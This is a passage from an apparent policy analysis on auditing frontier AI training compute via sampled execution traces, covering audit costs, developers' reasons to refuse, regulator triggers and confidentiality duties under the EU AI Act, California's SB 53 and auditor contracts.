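Recording a sample of traces would cost the developer little compared with the audit. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that 10^25 FLOP of compute costs about $7 million. For a run that size, tracing one step in a thousand would add about $7,000 if tracing doubled the length of each traced step. Tracing every step would add $350,000 if it slowed training by 5 per cent.

By the estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a first-level audit would cost 4 to 9 per cent as much as this training run, and a second-level audit at least 14 per cent. At the same price per FLOP, a $1 million audit would cost about 4 per cent as much as a training run the size of Llama 3 405B's. These audits examine much more than compute, so checking traces would account for only part of their cost.

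The company under audit often pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to press for unwelcome evidence. For audits at its third level, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the money come from another source. In cloud audits, the provider would initially pay to collect the records and calculate the totals, and would probably pass some of the cost on to customers.

### Why developers might refuse

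A developer can reasonably argue that requiring a trace is excessive when the law accepts an estimate within 30 per cent. If its model is clearly above the threshold, a more accurate estimate changes none of its duties. If the model is near the threshold, the developer may have a less defensible reason to refuse, because a more accurate estimate could bring the model under stricter rules.

Theft is another concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. An auditor who kept traces from several developers would be an attractive target, even without any model weights. Erben and colleagues found that DeepSeek was the only major developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation. Traces from the other developers could therefore reveal a good deal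 that is not public.

Auditors still have good reasons to ask for traces. The usual check on a declared FLOP total is circular if the developer derived its utilisation figure from its own FLOP count, and a developer that owns its data centres may also supply the chip-hours. A trace lets the auditor test individual operations, and a developer would find it harder to invent millions of consistent operations than to change one number in a form.

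A regulator has the strongest case for requesting traces when a figure is disputed. It could accept chip-hours from most developers and request sampled traces only when two estimates disagreed, the total was close to a threshold, or the developer claimed that much of its chip time went on work the law excludes. This would reduce the number of people who saw the traces.

### What the recipient would owe

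Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. It also limits authorities to requesting data strictly necessary for their task. A developer could use that limit to argue for a reduced trace, or for an inspection on its own premises, if either would answer the Commission's question.

California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they have to publish. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. These provisions deal with publication and would not by themselves govern a trace that a developer gave to a private auditor, so the developer and auditor would need a contract.

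That contract should cover the trace file and anything the auditor can infer from it. Trade-secret law in the EU and the US generally permits reverse engineering of lawfully obtained material unless a duty of confidentiality forbids it. The contract would therefore have to list the architecture, the parallelism layout and the training settings as protected information, whether the auditor read them directly or calculated them.

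It should also state who may see the trace, which results may leave the room and when the auditor must delete its copies. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests limiting the most sensitive information to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. Those team members might also have to avoid working for the developer's competitors for a time, because it is difficult to enforce a confidentiality agreement on what someone remembers.
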